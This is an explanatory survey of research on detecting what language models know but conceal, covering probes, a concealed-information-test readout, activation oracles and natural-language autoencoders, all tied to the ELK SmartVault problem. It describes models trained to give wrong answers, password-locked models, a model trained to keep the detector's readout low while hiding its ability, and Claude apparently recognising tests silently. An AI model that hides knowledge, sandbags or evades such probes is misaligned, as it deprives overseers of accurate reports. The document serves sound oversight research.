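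Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, compared two ways of identifying a model's right answers, agreement among its repeated answers and a readout of its internal state. An honest model answered trivia questions several times, and the comparison covered questions it had answered both rightly and wrongly. Picking one of its answers at random would have been right 42 per cent of the time. Agreement identified the right answer 56 per cent of the time, barely more than the 54 per cent that a method could achieve from the wording of the candidate answers alone. The internal readout reached 71 per cent. The comparison puts agreement at a disadvantage, however, because it excludes every question on which the model always gave the same answer.

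### Probes that read the answer

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as the model processes text. Researchers can look for the answer in those numbers with a probe, the small readout that Burns and colleagues used for contrast-consistent search. When they have labelled examples, they collect activations for statements they know to be true or false, fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups, and apply it to new statements.

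Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether probes still work when a model's answers are wrong. They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" appears. In one of their 12 sets of questions, the Bob version accepts a sum as correct if its first digit is one too high. Training eight base models on each set produced 96 models that answer the same question differently depending on the name.

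The researchers trained probes only on Alice's questions and then tested them on Bob's. If a probe had learned to predict what the model was about to say, it would have reproduced Bob's mistakes. The best type of probe instead recovered 89 per cent of the gap between the untruthful and truthful versions. In a harder test, which is closer to ELK, the researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. Given a random true statement and a random false one, the best probes scored the true one higher 79 per cent of the time. The figure was 53 per cent for a probe that followed Bob's errors and 87 per cent for one trained on correct labels, so the best probes closed about three quarters of the gap between those two.

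Probes on the middle layers usually gave the right answer whichever name was in the prompt, while probes on later layers sometimes matched the answer the model was about to output. Contrast-consistent search did worse when unlabelled hard questions were added to its training data. It closed 54 per cent of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 per cent when trained on all the questions.

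Dingeto extended this work to models that hide what they know and to models that have lost it. The method imitates the Concealed Information Test, in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and measures which one gets the strongest physical response. The method replaces the physical response with the model's activations at the end of each answer option. On questions the model has answered correctly, it averages the difference in activations between the right option and the wrong ones, which gives a direction. It then scores each option of a new question by how far its activations point in that direction. Ten questions were enough to find a direction that picked the right option 82 per cent of the time.

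The method found the right option 70 to 87 per cent of the time in eight models, from five families, that had been told to give wrong answers. On questions whose answers the models didn't know, it found the right option 28 to 40 per cent of the time. The next table gives results for models changed by other kinds of training. A "password-locked" model shows its ability only when the prompt contains a password. Circuit-breaking is training that disrupts a model's processing of certain subjects, and unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge.

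| Change to the model | Right option found | Right option found on questions it never knew |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to give wrong answers without a trigger | 85% | 30% |
| Password-locked | 93% | about 30% |
| Circuit-broken | 90% | about 30% |
| Unlearning | 39% | 35% |

Before unlearning, the figure in the last row was 85 per cent. The readout therefore stayed high when a model could still produce the answer under the right conditions, and when it couldn't, the readout dropped almost to the level expected if it didn't know the answer. One of the other unlearned models lost only part of the signal.

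It is harder to show that a model is concealing what it knows on a single question. Using the model trained to give wrong answers, Dingeto tried to distinguish questions whose answers it was concealing from questions it couldn't answer. Given one question of each kind, the detector ranked them correctly 72 per cent of the time. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest cases would catch only about 32 per cent of concealed ones, so one flag is weak evidence. Over 100 independent questions the difference would be clear, with about 10 flags for an honest model and about 32 for a concealing one.

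These models concealed their knowledge by giving wrong answers, so the detector could compare the answer they gave with the option they seemed to recognise. A reporter that says "unknown" has chosen no option to compare, but investigators could still measure how strongly the model recognises its top option, as Dingeto did for questions without a fixed list of answers. On trivia, that measure distinguished answers the model was concealing from answers it did not know in 78 per cent of pairs.

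A low reading doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. Dingeto also trained a model to keep the readout low while hiding its ability. The readout fell to the level expected of a model that doesn't know the answers, although this one could still answer 71 per cent of the questions when triggered. Trainers might produce the same result by accident if they penalised reporters whenever a probe disagreed with an "unknown".

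### Truth or human opinion

All these probes were trained on questions with known answers. On such questions, what is true usually matches what an informed person would believe, so a probe that tracks human opinion can fit the training data as well as one that tracks truth. A probe that tracks human opinion would itself be a human simulator.

Mallen and colleagues acknowledge a version of this ambiguity. Training on Alice's answers could find either the correct answer or "what the model will output". Their experiment separates those two, but it doesn't separate the correct answer from what people believe, because people can work out the sums and look up the cities. The controls in Dingeto show that the readout isn't just detecting the model's next word, but they have the same limit, because the questions come from standard tests whose answers people know.

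A probe that reads human opinion could also make a reporter's honest "unknown" look like concealment. In the case of the repeated memory access, the person is almost certain that nobody has tampered with the camera, but the predictor is not. The probe would find the person's firm "no tampering" in the predictor's state, and the reporter would seem to be hiding it.

One reply is that a weighted sum is too simple to simulate a person, so it can only detect something the model already represents. That rules out a probe that works out human opinion for itself, but models trained on human writing already represent opinions, as the probes of Farquhar and colleagues and of Moore and colleagues showed. A simple probe could therefore be tracking either truth or opinion.

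The success of the quirky-model probes is better evidence. The probes could have learned to follow the model's output, but in the middle layers most of them didn't. If models tend to represent truth more prominently than whatever else fits the labels, probes may usually find the truth. This is a reason for optimism about ordinary questions, but less so about tampering that no person understands, since nobody has written about it.

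Researchers could test the reply more directly with questions that people confidently get wrong. They would train a probe on questions that people get right, then apply it to popular misconceptions that the model has learned to recognise as false. A probe that tracked popular opinion would classify the misconceptions as true. But researchers could mark the results only if some people already knew the truth, and the model may have learned it from those people.

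A probe can also be useful without being very accurate. Mallen and colleagues point out that its mistakes only have to differ from those in the model's answers and those human judges make. If a person approves a plan and the probe outputs "gone", the disagreement is a reason to hold the plan back, even if the probe is often wrong. A probe that tracks human opinion would rarely give this warning, because it would usually agree with the person.

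They also tried a method that doesn't need to identify the truth. It learns what the probe readings from all the layers normally look like on Alice's easy questions, then flags questions where the pattern is unusual. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's almost perfectly, except where Bob's rule was hard for the models to learn. Averaged over all the question sets, it separated about 95 per cent of pairs correctly. In the SmartVault, a plan that fools the camera might produce an unusual pattern, but so might a safe plan that is merely new. The operator would have to learn from experience how often safe plans are flagged.

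### Features for known and unknown names

Investigators can sometimes judge an "unknown" without the answer itself. It would help them to know whether the model treats the subject as one it has information about. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

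"Do I Know This Entity?" tested small Gemma 2 models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got everything wrong. The paper then looked for features that were active mostly on one group. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "LeBron James", and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and to "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist. The same two features distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories.

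The researchers artificially strengthened the features to test whether they affect the model's answers. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the smaller chat model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed the "unknown" feature's direction from the model's weights, refusals dropped sharply. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger models they tried.

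In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which features for declining to answer are active by default and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. A reporter that inherited this mechanism might abstain selectively, answering "unknown" simply because a plan looked unfamiliar, whatever the predictor had worked out about the diamond.

A model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about the person. It might know a player's birthplace and team but not his height, and Ferrando and colleagues would still class the player as known. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) finds that even small models can tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but only larger models reliably recall facts about less common subjects. In the same work, a version of Gemma 4 refused all five times for 28 of 42 real but obscure athletes,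 24 of 42 invented ones, and 7 of 42 classed as known.

A familiarity feature would help little with the SmartVault's main question, because the diamond is familiar in every plan, including plans in which the predictor can no longer track it. An investigator who relied on the feature would wrongly accuse an honest reporter that answered "unknown" in those cases. Ferrando and colleagues also found features that seem to represent uncertainty and help predict wrong answers, which are closer to what an investigator needs.

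### Models that read another model's activations

Each kind of question needs a separate probe. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a language model, the oracle, to take activations as part of its input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. It trains on about a million examples of tasks such as guessing the words near an activation and answering questions about the instructions a model was given.

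The oracles were not trained on activations from models with secrets, but they outperformed the earlier internal methods on all three types of these models built by Cywiński and colleagues. They found the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier internal method, and scored 59 per cent on the coded instruction, compared with 52 per cent. The oracles often guessed because Karvonen and colleagues had not trained them to express uncertainty.

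An oracle is close to what ARC meant by a reporter, and *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026) shows how easily its answers can mislead. When asked what number a model was about to give for a sum, the oracle kept giving the same few numbers regardless of the sum. Another test used two versions of each puzzle, one with a necessary piece of information and one without it. The researchers placed identical words in the model's reasoning on both versions, so that only the model's internal state could indicate whether the information was missing. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of 54 cases.

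The researchers also tried the oracle on censored Chinese models. It answered at least as well without their activations. The oracle was a copy of a Qwen model and already knew the censored facts, so its correct answers were not evidence of what the censored models knew. Investigators should always repeat an oracle's test without the activations and count only the improvement the activations produce.

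Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, fixed some of these problems with better training questions and activations from several layers. The score on their test for invented details rose from 69 to 85 per cent. They also found that the original oracles tended to answer "no" to everything. On one task this made an oracle's answers no better than chance, although the strength of its "no" still ranked 83 per cent of pairs correctly. They think this tendency explains much of the earlier failure to detect when a model was just agreeing with its user. It may not explain all of it, because the ranking scores in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* were also low, at about 55 to 60 per cent.

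An oracle's answers are much more reliable when its samples agree. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. When Bauer and colleagues accepted an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3 per cent of the accepted answers were right. But only 19.4 per cent of the items met that threshold, which amounts to answering "unknown" on the other four fifths.

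*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that training an oracle on the activations of a model that hides a word can make the oracle blind to that word rather than especially good at detecting it. A reporter trained on a predictor's own network could develop a similar blind spot. Investigators could check for this by using an oracle from a version of the predictor that never learned to hide anything.

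Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used no questions or labelled answers in the main part of training. One model describes an activation, another reconstructs the activation from the description, and both learn to make the reconstruction more accurate. This closely resembles the earlier scheme of rewarding a reporter for helping a second AI, so ARC's objection about a private code applies here too.

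Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree that nothing in their objective requires the descriptions to mean what they seem to mean. They keep the descriptions readable by first training both models on written summaries and then discouraging large changes in style. The descriptions are often informative, but they also include made-up details, such as the name of a king when the text mentions only a dynasty. A claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

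The researchers used these descriptions to find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. They couldn't look up what the model believed, so they checked the descriptions by changing the inputs. The descriptions mentioned testing more often for transcripts of tests than for real use, and less often when the researchers made a test more realistic. An investigator could apply the same check to the SmartVault by varying how much evidence of a theft the predictor receives. If readings of "gone" don't become more common as the evidence grows, they probably don't reflect what the predictor knows.

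### Information that the model cannot use

A probe can also find an answer that the predictor never computed. In the earlier example of the guards' timetable and the door log, a powerful probe could combine the two records by itself. Its correct answer would show only that the information was present, so the reporter's "unknown" could still be honest.

Simple probes reduce this risk because they can compute little themselves. But Mallen and colleagues found that even probes with random weights often separated true statements from false ones reasonably well, once the researchers had used labelled examples to decide which end of the scale meant "true". Investigators should therefore compare a probe with random ones, and with the same kind of probe trained on the predictor's raw inputs.

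Changing the activations provides stronger evidence that the model uses what the probe reads. When Dingeto added the "recognised" direction to a wrong option, the model chose that option 19 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for random directions. The direction can therefore influence the answer, but an attempt to show that the model needs it was inconclusive. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) draws the same distinction in an audit of the "known" and "unknown" features, since a feature that changes behaviour when researchers amplify it may play little part in the model's normal operation.

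A model can also retrieve a fact when asked one way but fail when asked another. Karvonen and colleagues taught models the favourite foods, sports and games of 100 invented people. The models were right more than 80 per cent of the time on open questions, such as what someone's favourite food was, but did hardly better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. A model that answers "unknown" to a yes-or-no question might therefore be honestly reporting that it could not retrieve the fact. An operator should at least ask the question in several forms before accusing a reporter of withholding what it knows.

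Unlearning raises the hardest borderline cases. Dingeto counts knowledge as hidden if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without changing the model's weights, and as erased if none of them can. But a little more training often restores part of what a model has "unlearned", so the weights must still contain something that makes relearning easy. Operators could adopt Dingeto's distinction by announcing that a reporter's allowance for extra computation doesn't include retraining.
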